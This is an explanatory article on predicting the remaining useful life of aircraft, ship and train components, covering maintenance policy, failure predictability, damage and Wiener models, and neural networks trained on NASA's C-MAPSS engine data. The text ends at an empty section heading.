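# AI prediction of remaining useful life in aircraft, ships and trains: risks, human interface and responsibility

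## How maintenance is decided and where life prediction enters

Remaining useful life (RUL) is how much longer a component can do its job, measured in flight hours, running hours or cycles of use. Nobody knows it for certain until the component fails. Airlines, navies and railways estimate it with software, called a predictor, that turns sensor and usage data into a forecast, and they increasingly use that forecast to schedule maintenance. Someone who trusts the forecast may take an aircraft out of service a week early, or leave a pump in place on a ship that is about to sail.

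Cost explains much of the interest in life prediction. Airlines spent $94 billion on maintenance in 2023, about 11% of their expenses, according to industry figures cited in Rajamani's 2025 conference paper, *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*. IVHM, or integrated vehicle health management, is the industry's name for this kind of monitoring. Engines account for nearly half the cost of maintaining an aircraft, so a jet-engine bearing is a reasonable running example.

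### Four ways to decide when to change a bearing

A main bearing supports the engine's spinning shaft on balls or rollers that run between steel rings. Under repeated load, the steel fatigues and small pits form in its surface. Balls or rollers knock when they cross a pit, and a vibration sensor on the engine casing can often detect the knocking well before the bearing breaks up.

The simplest policy is corrective maintenance, which means repairing a part only after it fails. *An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive* (Teubert, Pohya and Gorospe, 2023), a study for NASA and the German Aerospace Center, gives the coffee machine as an example of where this is sensible. In an aircraft engine, running a bearing until it seizes means a shutdown in flight.

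Fixed-interval maintenance replaces a part at a set age, whatever its condition. Engineers use records of past failures to choose an age that most parts reach without failing. Teubert and colleagues give the example of a pump whose failures cluster around 18 months. An owner who accepts a 1% risk of failure rebuilds the pump at 17 months, so 99 in 100 pumps are rebuilt before they would have failed.

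That waste is tolerable if failures really do cluster at some age. For bearings they may not. ABS's *Guidance Notes on Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2004), from the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, gives roller and ball bearings as its example of random failure, where the failure rate stays constant at every age. Suppose bearings fail at a steady rate of one per 20,000 running hours. The chance that one fails in the next 1,000 hours is 1 − e^(−1,000/20,000), or 4.9%, whether it is new or has already run 15,000 hours. Changing the old one costs money and leaves the risk where it was, or raises it a little, since every replacement brings some chance of a defective part or a fitting error. (Real bearings are less tidy than this. ABS also warns that poor lubrication drastically changes both the rate and the pattern.)

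Under condition-based maintenance, technicians remove the bearing when its vibration passes a limit, rather than at a fixed age. Predictive maintenance also forecasts when the bearing is likely to fail, using its present condition, a model of how damage grows and an estimate of future loads, and sets the removal date from that forecast. The industry uses these terms loosely, so it is hard to tell from a company's own description how much forecasting it does. ABS, for example, treats "predictive maintenance" as another name for condition monitoring.

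### Remaining useful life and the P-F interval

Kefalas (2023), in *Data-driven predictive maintenance and time-series applications*, gives a formal definition that reads, in words:

RUL at time t = (the first time from t onward at which the component's condition leaves its permitted limits) − t

If the engine has run 8,000 hours and the predictor projects that vibration will cross its limit at 8,240, the bearing's remaining useful life (RUL) is 240 hours. If an engineer then lowers the limit so that the projected curve crosses it at 8,150, the RUL drops to 150 hours, although the bearing has not changed. End of life in this sense is a threshold that people set. Kefalas notes that a component can reach it while still running, though below standard.

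RUL is also a random quantity, because future loads and the growth of damage both vary. A single figure does not show how widely the actual life could vary. For example, two bearings may each have an even chance of lasting 240 hours, while one has a 10% chance of failing within 200 hours and the other a 10% chance of failing within 60. Waiting 150 hours for a hangar slot is therefore much riskier for the second bearing.

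The P-F interval is the time between when deterioration first becomes detectable (P, for potential failure) and functional failure (F). It applies to a type of failure and a method of detecting it, whereas RUL applies to an individual part, such as one bearing, at a given time. Before P, predictions rely on little more than age and usage. In ABS's example, if the interval is six months and inspections are monthly, staff have at least five months between discovery and failure. ABS's rule of thumb is to leave no more than half the P-F interval between inspections.

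For the engine bearing, suppose pitting usually shows in the vibration 300 flight hours before failure. Inspection every 150 hours then leaves at least 150 hours to act, or fifteen days for an aircraft that flies ten hours a day. A bearing that deteriorates faster might have a P-F interval of only 60 hours. Inspection every 150 hours would then have a 60-in-150 chance, or 40%, of detecting the pitting, and the other 60% of such bearings would fail without warning. A sensor that reports after every flight would catch most of these failures in advance, which is a large part of the appeal of continuous monitoring, but the operator (the airline, navy or railway that runs the machine) would still have only six days to act.

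Those six days do not prevent the bearing from failing, but they give staff time to avoid the consequences. Reliabilityweb, a trade publication, gives the example of a pump that feeds a water tank and has a bearing that "is doomed whatever happens". Fitting a new bearing takes four hours, but if the pump fails unnoticed, the tank holds only two and a half hours of water by the time the low-level alarm sounds. With a vibration warning, staff can fill the tank first, which gives them five hours to do the repair.

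### Reliability-centred maintenance and MSG-3

Somebody has to choose among these policies for each of the thousands of parts on an aircraft. Until well into the 1960s, airlines mostly went by age, completely overhauling units after a set number of operating hours. Engineers at United Airlines found that this achieved little for most complex items, because an item that can fail in many ways has no age at which failure becomes much more likely. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), written at United for the US Department of Defense, set out the alternative.

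Reliability-centred maintenance starts from the consequences of failure. For the bearing, analysts write down its function (holding the shaft in place), what counts as failure, and how failure would affect the aircraft. They then look for a suitable task among the four kinds Nowlan and Heap allow: inspecting for signs of approaching failure, reworking the item by a certain age, discarding it by a certain age, or testing for a hidden failure that has already happened. Inspection suits a bearing that knocks before it breaks. A turbine disk can fail without such signs, and in one of their examples the airline discards a disk at 15,000 flights or 30,000 hours, whichever comes first. If failure threatens safety and no task reduces the risk enough, the designers must change the design.

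MSG-3 is the airline industry's version of this method. The trade body Airlines for America publishes it, and manufacturers use it to draw up the maintenance schedule for each new type of aircraft. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024), the manufacturer contributes its knowledge of the design, airlines their experience of operating and repairing aircraft, and regulators their knowledge of the rules. The manufacturer writes a report, an industry committee accepts it and the FAA approves it, all before the first aircraft reaches a customer. The report lists the minimum tasks and how often to do them. Each airline builds its own programme on that list but may not delete the tasks that the analysis classes as safety tasks. A separate mandatory document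 contains the life limits on parts such as turbine disks.

This approach saved a great deal of labour. Rajamani repeats Nowlan and Heap's comparison of two similar major structural inspections, which took 4 million hours of labour on the Douglas DC-8 and 66,000 on the much bigger Boeing 747. The 747 was also a newer design, so the method can't explain the whole difference. Still, a predictor is added to a maintenance system that has already cut a great deal of needless work and has a stated reason for each task that remains.

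### From a sensor reading to a signature

Rajamani divides the handling of a sensor reading into five steps: sense, acquire, transmit, analyse and act. Engine vibration was one of the first quantities handled this way. In 1973 the FAA ordered airlines to monitor imbalance in the spinning parts of engines on large aircraft.

The sensor on the casing produces a continuous signal, which a unit on board samples and typically reduces to a few numbers per flight. Some aircraft send these numbers to the ground by radio datalink, while others hold them until someone downloads them after landing. According to Aircraft IT's vendor listing *Airplane Health Management*, Boeing's tool of that name uses datalink for engine oil levels, tyre pressures and similar readings. On the ground, the predictor compares the new numbers with the engine's past and with other engines. For example, if vibration has climbed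 from 40% to 70% of its limit over the last sixty flights, the estimated RUL might fall below a threshold that engineers have set, triggering an alert.

An engineer in the operator's maintenance control centre usually reads the alert first and decides whether to believe it by checking it against fault messages, earlier repairs and the manuals. Without a live link, staff may wait up to an hour for the download and then match faults to warnings by hand (Airbus, 2022). The engineer can dismiss the alert, watch the trend for a few more flights or request maintenance work.

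If the request goes ahead, the planner decides when and where to take the aircraft out of service. Location can matter as much as timing. Aviation Today's *IOT, Data Analytics Drive New Airplane Health Monitoring Strategies* reported that easyJet flew to more than 130 airports but kept maintenance staff and spares at only 35 of them, so a few days' notice could let the airline route a suspect aircraft to a base that had the part. The planner weighs the bearing life lost by an early change against the cost of a breakdown far from such a base.

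The maintainer, the technician who does the work, then inspects the engine and decides what the physical evidence is. Metal particles in the oil or visible damage confirm the alert, while a clean engine suggests it was false. Rajamani calls workshop findings the most direct check on whether the analysis was right, and complains that organisations often overlook this stage when they install monitoring.

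The certifying engineer comes last and signs that the aircraft is fit to return to service, based on the work, the inspection and sometimes the monitoring data. When the data is used this way, the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) requires the person who judges airworthiness from it to hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Someone who only adjusts the intervals in the maintenance programme may not need one. The design approval holder, the company whose design the regulator has approved, never handles the alert but sets the conditions for using it, including how often the aircraft must send data and how much may be missing. If too much is missing, maintainers may have to return to the manual check.

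Delays can make the chain fail even when every estimate in it is right. In the earlier example, the fast-deteriorating bearing fails six days after the first signs. If the datalink is down for two days, nobody reads the alert over a weekend, and the engineer then watches the trend for one more day, the planner has one day left to find an engine stand, a spare and a crew.

### Three uses of a prediction

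The same forecast can carry very different weight, depending on what the operator lets it change.

When the prediction is used only as added advice, the maintenance programme's requirements and inspection dates stay the same. An engineer who sees a falling RUL may order a spare or look at the bearing sooner. If the software misses a failure, the operator is about as well off as it would have been without the software, provided that staff don't skimp on inspections because it shows no warning.

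When an alert is used to trigger extra work, someone has to act on it. Company procedure may require an inspection within 25 flight hours, or removal of the part within 100. The required maintenance tasks are still done, so a missed failure is no worse than before, but false alerts now cause harm because each one takes a machine out of service and makes a maintainer open up a healthy assembly. ABS warns that too much maintenance can itself raise the failure rate, through human error and early failures of newly fitted parts.

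When a prediction replaces a required task, that task can no longer catch the failures the prediction misses. Suppose 100 bearings are going to fail, and the required inspection and the predictor would each miss 10 of them. If the misses are independent, only about one bearing gets past both. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because a bearing that breaks up very fast gives either method little time to detect it. If the inspection is cancelled, 10 get through. The operator saves the labour of inspecting but has only the level of protection it had before it bought the software. That may be acceptable for a cabin fan, but for a main bearing it needs strong evidence.

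Regulation also becomes stricter as more depends on the data. Under FAA guidance, an operator needs no authorisation for tasks it sets itself that don't affect airworthiness, but it does need authorisation to use the data to judge airworthiness or adjust required tasks. When the data become the sole source for such decisions, the FAA calls this maintenance credit. According to Airbus slides for a conference of IATA, the airlines' international trade association, this route opened in MSG-3 in April 2018, when an international board of regulators accepted health monitoring as an optional alternative to a classic scheduled task. SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), an engineering standard, bases the integrity required of the whole chain, in the air and on the ground, on what a failure could do to the aircraft.

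### How far operators use such tools

Life prediction plays a smaller part in aircraft maintenance than the brochures suggest, according to the best available survey. Teubert and colleagues interviewed 24 specialists from airlines, manufacturers, regulators and research bodies, and concluded in 2023 that aircraft were still mainly repaired after failure or maintained at fixed intervals, with a few condition-based applications. Much of what companies called predictive was simple trending, and some of it was condition monitoring under a newer name. Missing data is part of the problem, and Darren Macer of Boeing told them, "We're woefully undersensed."

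Jet engines were the clear exception because their makers often maintain them for a fixed price per flight hour, and so pay for every avoidable removal themselves. Helicopters, whose health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) track vibration in the transmission, had seen limited success.

Many companies offer monitoring products. Airlines had Airbus's Airman monitoring software more than twenty years before 2022, and Teubert and colleagues list Airbus's later Skywise platform alongside products from Boeing, GE, Rolls-Royce, Honeywell, KLM and Lufthansa. Two years after their survey, Rajamani found that most monitoring functions in service still had no effect on safety. Companies had installed them to save money, so they entered service without much regulatory scrutiny. This suggests that, in the terms used above, the functions serve as advice or triggers far more often than they replace tasks.

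News reports from 2026 describe wider adoption of AI maintenance tools. In June, Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* reported that Aer Lingus was deploying a planning platform called AISmartPlan. *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform With Microsoft* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that Boeing introduced Dataliner, an AI maintenance platform it built with Microsoft, on 20 October. The launch and deployment are good evidence that companies are selling and buying these tools, but not of how many failing bearings the tools catch.

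Teubert and colleagues quote a US Department of Energy estimate that a well-designed predictive programme can cut maintenance costs by 30%, and a consultancy's estimate that airlines could save as much as $3 billion. The first comes from a 2010 guide to good operations and maintenance practice in general and the second is a projection, so neither measures what an airline has saved. The same study found that the industry had no standard method for calculating an aircraft's life-cycle cost, so an airline that wanted to check such a figure against its own fleet would first have to choose a method.

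## Choosing components whose failure can be predicted

A predictor helps with failures that build up over weeks, but not with those that happen in a moment. An engineer deciding where to use one therefore has to look at each way a component can fail. A pump's bearings may wear slowly while its drive shaft can snap without warning, so only some of the pump's failures may be predictable.

### Three conditions

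Condition-based maintenance, and any forecast built on it, depends on three conditions:

- There is a definable sign that failure is coming.
- The P-F interval is reasonably consistent.
- Monitoring happens more often than that interval.

Even a crude inspection leaves little to opinion if the warning sign is clearly defined. Nowlan and Heap reproduce an airline's instructions for an engine in which 24 bolts hold an air seal between two stages of the turbine. Broken bolts rattle when someone turns the fan slowly, so the maintainer listens at the tail of the engine and counts the rattles. The engine can stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but if there are four or more, maintainers must look inside with a borescope (a viewing tube) within 75 hours. Better software won't help if neither a sensor nor an inspection can reveal the fault.

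To see why consistency matters, suppose a gearbox fault always shows in the vibration 200 flight hours before the gearbox fails. Checking the vibration every 100 flight hours is then enough, because it leaves at least 100 hours to act.

Suppose instead that the interval varies from 50 to 400 hours, with every length equally likely. A gearbox with a 50-hour interval has an even chance of failing between checks, and overall about 3.6% of gearboxes fail with no warning. If the operator needs 50 hours to find a spare and a hangar slot, about 14% give too little warning. Protection has got worse even though the average interval has risen from 200 hours to 225. Checking every 25 hours would catch every gearbox before it failed and cut the share of late or missing warnings to 3.6%, but it would take four times the inspection work.

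The variation also makes maintenance more expensive, because staff who can't tell a fast-failing gearbox from a slow one have to remove every gearbox soon after the first sign of a fault, although most would have run for much longer. A predictor can help if vibration climbs faster in the gearboxes that will fail sooner. If it doesn't, the predictor can only give the range staff already know, between 50 and 400 hours.

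Checks can also become more frequent as damage grows. In another of Nowlan and Heap's examples, hot gas burns holes in the fixed vanes at the front of a turbine. Inspectors check the vanes again after 600 hours if the holes are small, and after 200 or 75 hours as the holes get bigger. At the last stage, the aircraft is allowed a single period of up to 30 hours to fly back for an engine change.

### What age reveals about failure

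Age is the easiest basis for a forecast, since every operator already records it. As United Airlines lengthened the time between overhauls, its engineers plotted how likely each type of item was to fail at a given age, if it had survived that long. The curves fell into six patterns, and in 1978 Nowlan and Heap published the share of items that followed each one.

| How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of items | Typical example |
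|---|---|---|
| High when new, then steady or slowly rising, then a sharp rise (the "bathtub curve") | 4% | Some simple parts that wear or fatigue |
| Steady or slowly rising, then a sharp rise | 2% | Piston engines |
| Slow rise with no clear wear-out age | 5% | Turbine engines |
| No wear-out: constant throughout, or constant after an early rise or fall (three patterns) | 89% | Electronics |

Only the items in the first two rows, 6% of the total, have a clear age at which to intervene. They include many simple parts, such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades. An age limit does not improve reliability for the 89%.

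An age limit that reduces failures may still not save money. Nowlan and Heap work through the figures for a turbine engine. With no limit, a million hours of flying produce about 552 failures. A rework limit of 2,000 hours cuts that to 416, but it also sends 302 engines to the shop before they fail. The airline avoids 136 failures but handles 166 more engines in total. On repair costs alone, the limit is worth having only if reworking a sound engine costs less than about 45% of repairing a failed one.

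The 89% comes from a study that compared failure with age. It doesn't show that most failures are random and therefore unpredictable, or that most equipment suits condition monitoring, though people often quote it as evidence for one or the other. An item with no wear-out age may still give clear signs before it fails, as many bearings do, or none, as with a good deal of electronics. The percentages also count types of item rather than failures, as Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains, so a few types could account for many of the breakdowns. NASA labels the data "UAL 1968", and aircraft have changed since then, so an engineer today should take the warning about age limits seriously but plot the curves again for their own fleet.

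### Sudden shocks

A bird strike at take-off can break an engine blade that was sound a second earlier. The P-F interval is zero, so no inspections could be frequent enough to catch the failure beforehand. Past records can still give an average rate. If a fleet has one damaging strike per 10,000 flights, each aircraft has about a 1% chance of one in its next 100 flights. But that chance is much the same for every aircraft on the same routes, so a planner can't use it to decide which one to bring in for maintenance.

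In *Route to Condition Based Maintenance in the Commercial Aviation Industry*, Daverschot, van Doeselaar and colleagues at Airbus treat bird strikes, lightning, hard landings and accidental impacts separately, as random events, and aim to assess the damage faster afterwards. After a hard landing, for example, software can estimate the loads on the structure from recorded flight data, which helps the airline decide what to do before the aircraft flies again.

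Some shocks leave a small crack that then grows. A P-F interval starts when the crack forms, and prediction becomes possible again if the crack is detectable.

### Resnikoff's conundrum

Even a gradual failure is hard to predict if it has hardly ever happened. The more serious a failure is, the harder maintenance teams work to prevent it, and the fewer examples there are to learn from. This problem is named after Howard Resnikoff, who wrote the mathematical companion to Nowlan and Heap's book. The consultant Daryl Mather describes it in Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)*, and adds that companies often redesign or replace equipment after a serious failure, so their few records may describe something they no longer use.

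Suppose 60 pumps a year would fail across a fleet without intervention. Inspections that catch 95% of these pumps before they fail leave three failures a year to study. If inspections catch 99%, the fleet has one failure every 20 months, which is very good for passengers but provides almost no data for training a predictor.

In the extreme case, no failures have been recorded. If 1,000 turbine discs reach retirement without a break, we can conclude from the count alone, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a break is below about 0.3% per disc. Showing that it is below one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million discs without a break.

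*A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso and colleagues, 2022) presents monitoring data from a train's compressed-air system that include three catastrophic failures (two air leaks and an oil leak). The company wanted at least two hours' warning so that it could get the train off the track safely. Even if a predictor caught all three failures, its true detection rate could still be below 50%. In aviation, *Rare Failure Prediction via Event Matching for Aerospace Applications* (2019) attributes the poor results of classical statistical models to the rarity of failures. It describes many aircraft applications as simple threshold rules that caught only simple faults and gave many false alerts.

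The conundrum is strongest for failures that threaten safety. A failure that only delays a flight may happen dozens of times a year in a large fleet, and the delays cost enough to make the failure worth predicting.

### Ways round the shortage of failures

Physical models calculate damage from the loads on a part, so they need fewer examples of failure. In the simplest kind, each flight uses up a fraction of the part's fatigue life. If a heavy flight uses 1/20,000 of that life and a light flight uses 1/60,000, then 12,000 heavy flights use 60% of it and 12,000 light flights use 20%. Daverschot and colleagues want to do this calculation in much more detail for each airframe. They think the sensors already on board are typically sufficient, since an Airbus A350 records up to 3,500 parameters, compared with fewer than 100 on the first A300.

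A model covers only the kinds of damage its builders included, so a fatigue calculation may predict fatigue correctly and miss corrosion completely. Kai Goebel of the research company PARC told Teubert and colleagues that models often perform well in the laboratory and poorly in operation. A Rolls-Royce specialist told them that interactions between partly worn components are particularly hard to model. A thorough model of a single component can take years of expert work.

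Rig tests produce real failures where they can't hurt anyone. They are also slow and expensive, so engineers usually have only a few specimens, and Nowlan and Heap warn that test conditions never perfectly match actual service. Miller and Dubrawski (2020), in *System-Level Predictive Maintenance*, note that running a whole system until it fails is typically unaffordable or infeasible. A pump that lasts 9,000 hours alone on a bench may fail much sooner when it is heated by a nearby engine and shaken by a worn gearbox.

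Records of early damage are easier to collect than records of failure, because every cracked blade or worn bearing that a maintainer finds is an example of deterioration, even though nothing failed. Mather suggests also testing removed parts to find out how much useful life they had left. Without such a test, the record ends when the part is removed, and Nowlan and Heap doubted that people could usually judge from looking at a used part how likely it was to fail at some later age.

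These records also need careful handling because maintainers tend to remove the parts that look worst. Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Failure data censored by preventive maintenance*, therefore model the time of failure and the time of preventive removal as a pair. Counting each removal as a failure would make components look shorter-lived than they are. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes most industrial maintenance datasets as heavily censored, meaning that most of their histories end before a failure.

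A combination of these methods is probably enough to start with for a component that fails every few months somewhere in the fleet. But if a component has never failed in service, an engineer using them has to rely on a model that nobody has checked against the failure it is supposed to predict.

### Sorting the candidates

A workable selection procedure combines Nowlan and Heap's emphasis on consequences with the three conditions. The engineer lists the ways a component can fail and, for each, records what would happen if staff relied on the predictor and it gave no warning. If the crew wouldn't notice the failure, as with a backup system, the entry should describe what happens when the main system also fails.

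The engineer then checks the failure against the three conditions and looks for evidence that the sign really does precede it, whether from service, a rig or a tested model. A plausible mechanism without any such evidence counts as unpredictable for now. The two judgements together suggest a policy:

| If a failure is missed | Predictable | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| It costs only a repair | Predict if it is cheap to do so | Run to failure |
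| It disrupts operations | Predict: usually the best candidates | Set an age limit if there is a wear-out age; otherwise hold spares or add a backup |
| It threatens safety | Predict in addition to the required tasks; replace a task only with strong evidence | Set a life limit if tests support one; otherwise redesign |

A cabin fan that only moves air around the passengers belongs in the top row. Bearing wear may well provide good warning of failure, but that warning would save little money. Suppose 40 fans fail each year and an unplanned replacement costs $1,500 more than a planned one. Predicting half of those failures would save $30,000 a year, before the cost of sensors, software and false alerts. Most operators would do better to let the fans fail and keep spares. A fan that also cools electronics needed for flight is a different case, even if it has the same part number.

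**A hydraulic pump** is a much better candidate on an aircraft with other pumps to take over. Losing one then mainly causes delays and cancelled flights. Internal wear can show as falling pressure, rising temperature or metal in the fluid, and a large fleet has enough worn pumps to learn from. The engineer still has to separate the types of failure. If 14 of the last 20 failures came from gradual wear and six from burst seals or broken shafts, even a perfect wear predictor would miss 30% of failures. On a submarine, which has little room for duplicate systems, the same pump could move down to the bottom row.

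A turbine disc spins at high speed in the engine, and if it bursts, pieces can go through the casing. It is a life-limited part, so it must come out after a set number of flights or hours, however good it looks. Nowlan and Heap call this a safe-life limit and reserve it for critical failures that give no usable sign. (An economic-life limit exists to save money, and an airline sets it from its own failure records.) The manufacturer tests discs to find their average life, then divides that by a large factor, sometimes 3 or 4, to set the limit. If discs last 60,000 flights on average, a factor of 4 gives a limit of 15,000.

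Airlines discard discs at a life limit, although the discs would, on average, have lasted several times longer. The limit includes a safety factor because the tests are few and differ from real service, and a predictor of remaining life trained on the airline's data can't remove either uncertainty. Nowlan and Heap describe the purpose of the limit as "to avoid accumulating any failure data", so if the limit works, the airline will never have the failures it would need to test such a predictor. Monitoring can still give a reason to remove a disc early, but extending its life past the limit requires new test evidence, which an airline rarely has the facilities to produce.

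## Building a remaining-life predictor

After picking a gradual, detectable failure, an engineer chooses how to forecast it. A physical model calculates damage from the loads on a part. A statistical model fits a trend, plus random variation, to measurements of wear. A neural network learns from the sensor histories of machines that have already failed. Hybrids combine these approaches. The choice depends mostly on what data the operator has and how far ahead the forecast must reach, because every model must extrapolate beyond existing measurements.

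### Physical damage models

A crack in a metal part grows slightly each time the load on the part rises and falls. Engineers usually describe this with Paris' law, which makes the growth per load cycle depend on a power of the stress at the crack's tip. With a power of 4, which is realistic for many metals, and one load cycle per flight, the law reduces to:

growth per flight = k × (crack length)²

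The constant k depends on the material and rises with the fourth power of the load. If k is 0.00025 and lengths are in millimetres, a 2 mm crack grows by 0.001 mm on the next flight. If the part becomes unsafe at 10 mm, adding up the growth flight by flight gives:

RUL = (1/2 − 1/10) / 0.00025 = 1,600 flights

Extending the present growth rate in a straight line would give 8,000 flights. The physical model accounts for the crack speeding up before anyone has seen this crack do so. It can also estimate the effect of a change in use. If loads rise by 10%, the crack grows 46% faster and the part has about 1,090 flights left.

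Such a model needs material constants, a forecast of loads and a good estimate of the present damage, rather than failure records. If the crack is actually 2.5 mm long, the predicted life falls from 1,600 flights to 1,200. Some of the constants come from accelerated tests, which also require extrapolation. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an amplifier chip designed to run at 80°C. Engineers tested it for about six months at 150°C, 195°C and 237°C, so its predicted life at 80°C depends on a temperature formula that they didn't check below 150°C.

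### Statistical degradation processes

Often nobody knows the physics well enough, but some measurement rises steadily as the part wears. A Wiener process describes such a measurement as a straight-line trend plus accumulated random steps:

wear after t more cycles = present wear + μt + σB(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average wear per cycle, and σ is the diffusion, which sets the size of the random steps. B(t) is the random part, with mean zero and standard deviation √t.

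Take a pump with a wear index of 0.6 that fails when the index reaches 1.0, so the gap d is 0.4. The drift is 0.004 per cycle and the diffusion is 0.01. Then:

mean RUL = d/μ = 0.4 / 0.004 = 100 cycles

standard deviation of RUL = √(dσ²/μ³) = √(0.4 × 0.01² / 0.004³) = √625 = 25 cycles

The time at which the process first reaches the limit follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian, which has a longer tail on the late side. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of failure within t cycles is:

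P(failure within t) = Φ((μt − d)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μd/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + d)/(σ√t))

For this pump, that gives a 2.5% chance of failure within 60 cycles, 9% within 70 and 55% within 100. More than half of such pumps would fail before the mean remaining life of 100 cycles, because a few long-lasting ones pull the mean up, so planners can't treat 100 cycles as a safe period.

The forecast's standard deviation shrinks as the pump wears, but more slowly than the mean RUL. At a wear index of 0.9, the mean is 25 cycles and the standard deviation is 12.5, so the standard deviation has risen from a quarter of the mean to half of it.

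These figures are also based on the assumption that the engineer knows the drift exactly. If the only evidence is this pump's rise from 0 to 0.6 over 150 cycles, the standard error of the drift is 0.01/√150, or about 0.0008. A drift one standard error higher or lower would put the mean RUL at 83 or 126 cycles. Including this uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the RUL from 25 to roughly 32 cycles. Records from similar pumps can reduce the uncertainty, as long as the model lets the drift differ from pump to pump.

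In this example, the index would fall in about a third of cycles. Wear doesn't reverse, but such falls are acceptable in a noisy measurement. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) notes that two common alternatives, the gamma and inverse Gaussian processes, need data that only rise, while a Wiener process can handle fluctuations. A Wiener process can also represent wear that never reverses, if the drift outweighs the random part. Over 100 cycles, the pump's drift adds 0.4, while the random part is about 0.1.

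However, a sensor that shows no trend can't support this kind of forecast. *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out that the expected time to failure is infinite when there is no drift.

A statistical process needs regular measurements of something that tracks wear, and an agreed limit. It can work with few or no recorded failures, because every reading helps estimate the drift. But the basic Wiener process suits only straight-line wear, according to *Degradation-Based Maintenance Using Stochastic Filtering for Systems under Imperfect Maintenance*. Applied to the crack above, it would make much the same mistake as the 8,000-flight estimate. Engineers can let the drift change over time, but they then have to choose how it changes, using physical knowledge or data from parts that have already degraded further.

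### NASA's simulated engines

Neural networks need many complete engine histories, from healthy to failed. Airlines have few of these. Manufacturers and operators are also reluctant to share them, partly for legal reasons, according to Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*. Much of the research therefore uses simulated engines from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that models a large turbofan.

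The first datasets, also known as C-MAPSS, date from 2008. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues describe how they simulated the engines. Each engine started with a random amount of wear, and parts of it then lost airflow and efficiency at an exponential rate. The engine failed when a health index, the smallest of several operating margins, reached zero. Each flight produces one snapshot of 21 sensor readings and three operating settings. The simplest public set has 100 training engines, one type of fault and one operating condition, while the hardest has 249 engines, two types of fault and six conditions. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) covers 40 publications, 22 of which used the simplest set.

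N-CMAPSS, which Arias Chao and colleagues released in 2021, is more realistic. It simulates 128 engines and seven failure modes using flights recorded on a real airliner, and includes readings from throughout the climb, cruise and descent. Harder use also brings faults on sooner. In one set, an engine that flew long routes began to deteriorate abnormally after 19 flights, and one that flew short routes after 36.

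Even so, these engines age much faster than real ones, failing within roughly 100 flights rather than thousands. Their faults are limited to those that change airflow or efficiency, and neither dataset includes vibration or metal particles in the oil. A pitted main bearing would therefore not show up in either, so a network's score on these datasets doesn't indicate how well it would predict that fault.

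### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums and simple functions, and training consists of adjusting the weights. Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, follow a typical procedure on C-MAPSS:

1. They discard seven sensors that barely change, which leaves 14, and rescale each to run from 0 to 1. The scale comes from the training engines only, so that nothing about the test engines leaks into training.
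2. They cut each history into overlapping windows of 40 flights. An engine that lasts 200 flights gives 161 windows, each a grid of 40 × 14 numbers.
3. They label each window with the engine's remaining life at the last flight in it.
4. The network predicts a life for each window, and the training software changes the weights to reduce the squared error. It repeats this until the error on a held-back share of the data stops falling.

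Two designs are common. A convolutional network slides small filters along the window to find short patterns, such as a temperature that climbs over five flights. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes the flights in order and updates a running memory after each one. Hossain and colleagues train four networks of these and related types, and a further model to combine their predictions.

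On the simplest C-MAPSS set, their LSTM alone has a root-mean-square error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) of 12.9 flights, and the combination reduces this to 10.0. On a set with two types of fault, the combination's error is 8.6.

Data from engines that fly in varied conditions needs another processing step, because a change in altitude can shift a sensor reading more than wear does. Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, sort the flights in the hardest C-MAPSS set into six operating regimes and compare each reading with the average for its regime. Their LSTM then has an error of 15.7 flights, compared with 13.3 on the simplest set.

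Engineers can train such a network without modelling how an engine wears out, which is much of its appeal. But this also means that no physical model constrains its predictions when an engine differs from those in the training data. The network still produces an estimate for a fault that was absent from that data, and a plain network doesn't indicate that the estimate is unreliable.

Ramasso and Saxena describe a data-driven method that is easier to question. It stores the histories of past engines, finds those most like the present engine's, and combines their remaining lives into a prediction. An engineer can check whether the matches are close, but this method too lacks a useful match if no past engine failed in the same way.

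### Why training targets usually have a cap

The obvious training target is the number of flights until failure, but most C-MAPSS studies cap it at 125. If an engine fails at flight T, the target at flight t is:

target = min(125, T − t)

For an engine that lasts 300 flights, the target stays at 125 for the first 175 flights and then falls by one per flight. It starts out constant because a healthy engine's readings hardly change. They can't be used to tell an engine with 250 flights left from one with 200, so a network trained to do so would learn noise.

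A capped predictor's output of 125 therefore means "at least about 125". That may be enough to book a hangar slot for next month, but a planner can't use it to tell which engines will need replacing next year.

The cap also makes results look better. In the example, a predictor that always answered 125 would have zero error for the first 175 flights. A lower cap makes the task easier still. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) sets the caps for N-CMAPSS at the point where simulated damage reaches 5% of its final size, which gives caps of 28 to 43 flights, depending on the data set. Its best network has an average error of 3.5 flights, but it never has to predict more than 43.

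Of the 15 earlier N-CMAPSS studies they list, 11 didn't report whether they used a cap. One capped remaining life at 65 flights and another at 120. The cap of 120 probably had no effect, because the engines seldom last much beyond 100 flights. An engineer comparing the errors of two predictors should first find out what cap each one used.

### How a network can state its own uncertainty

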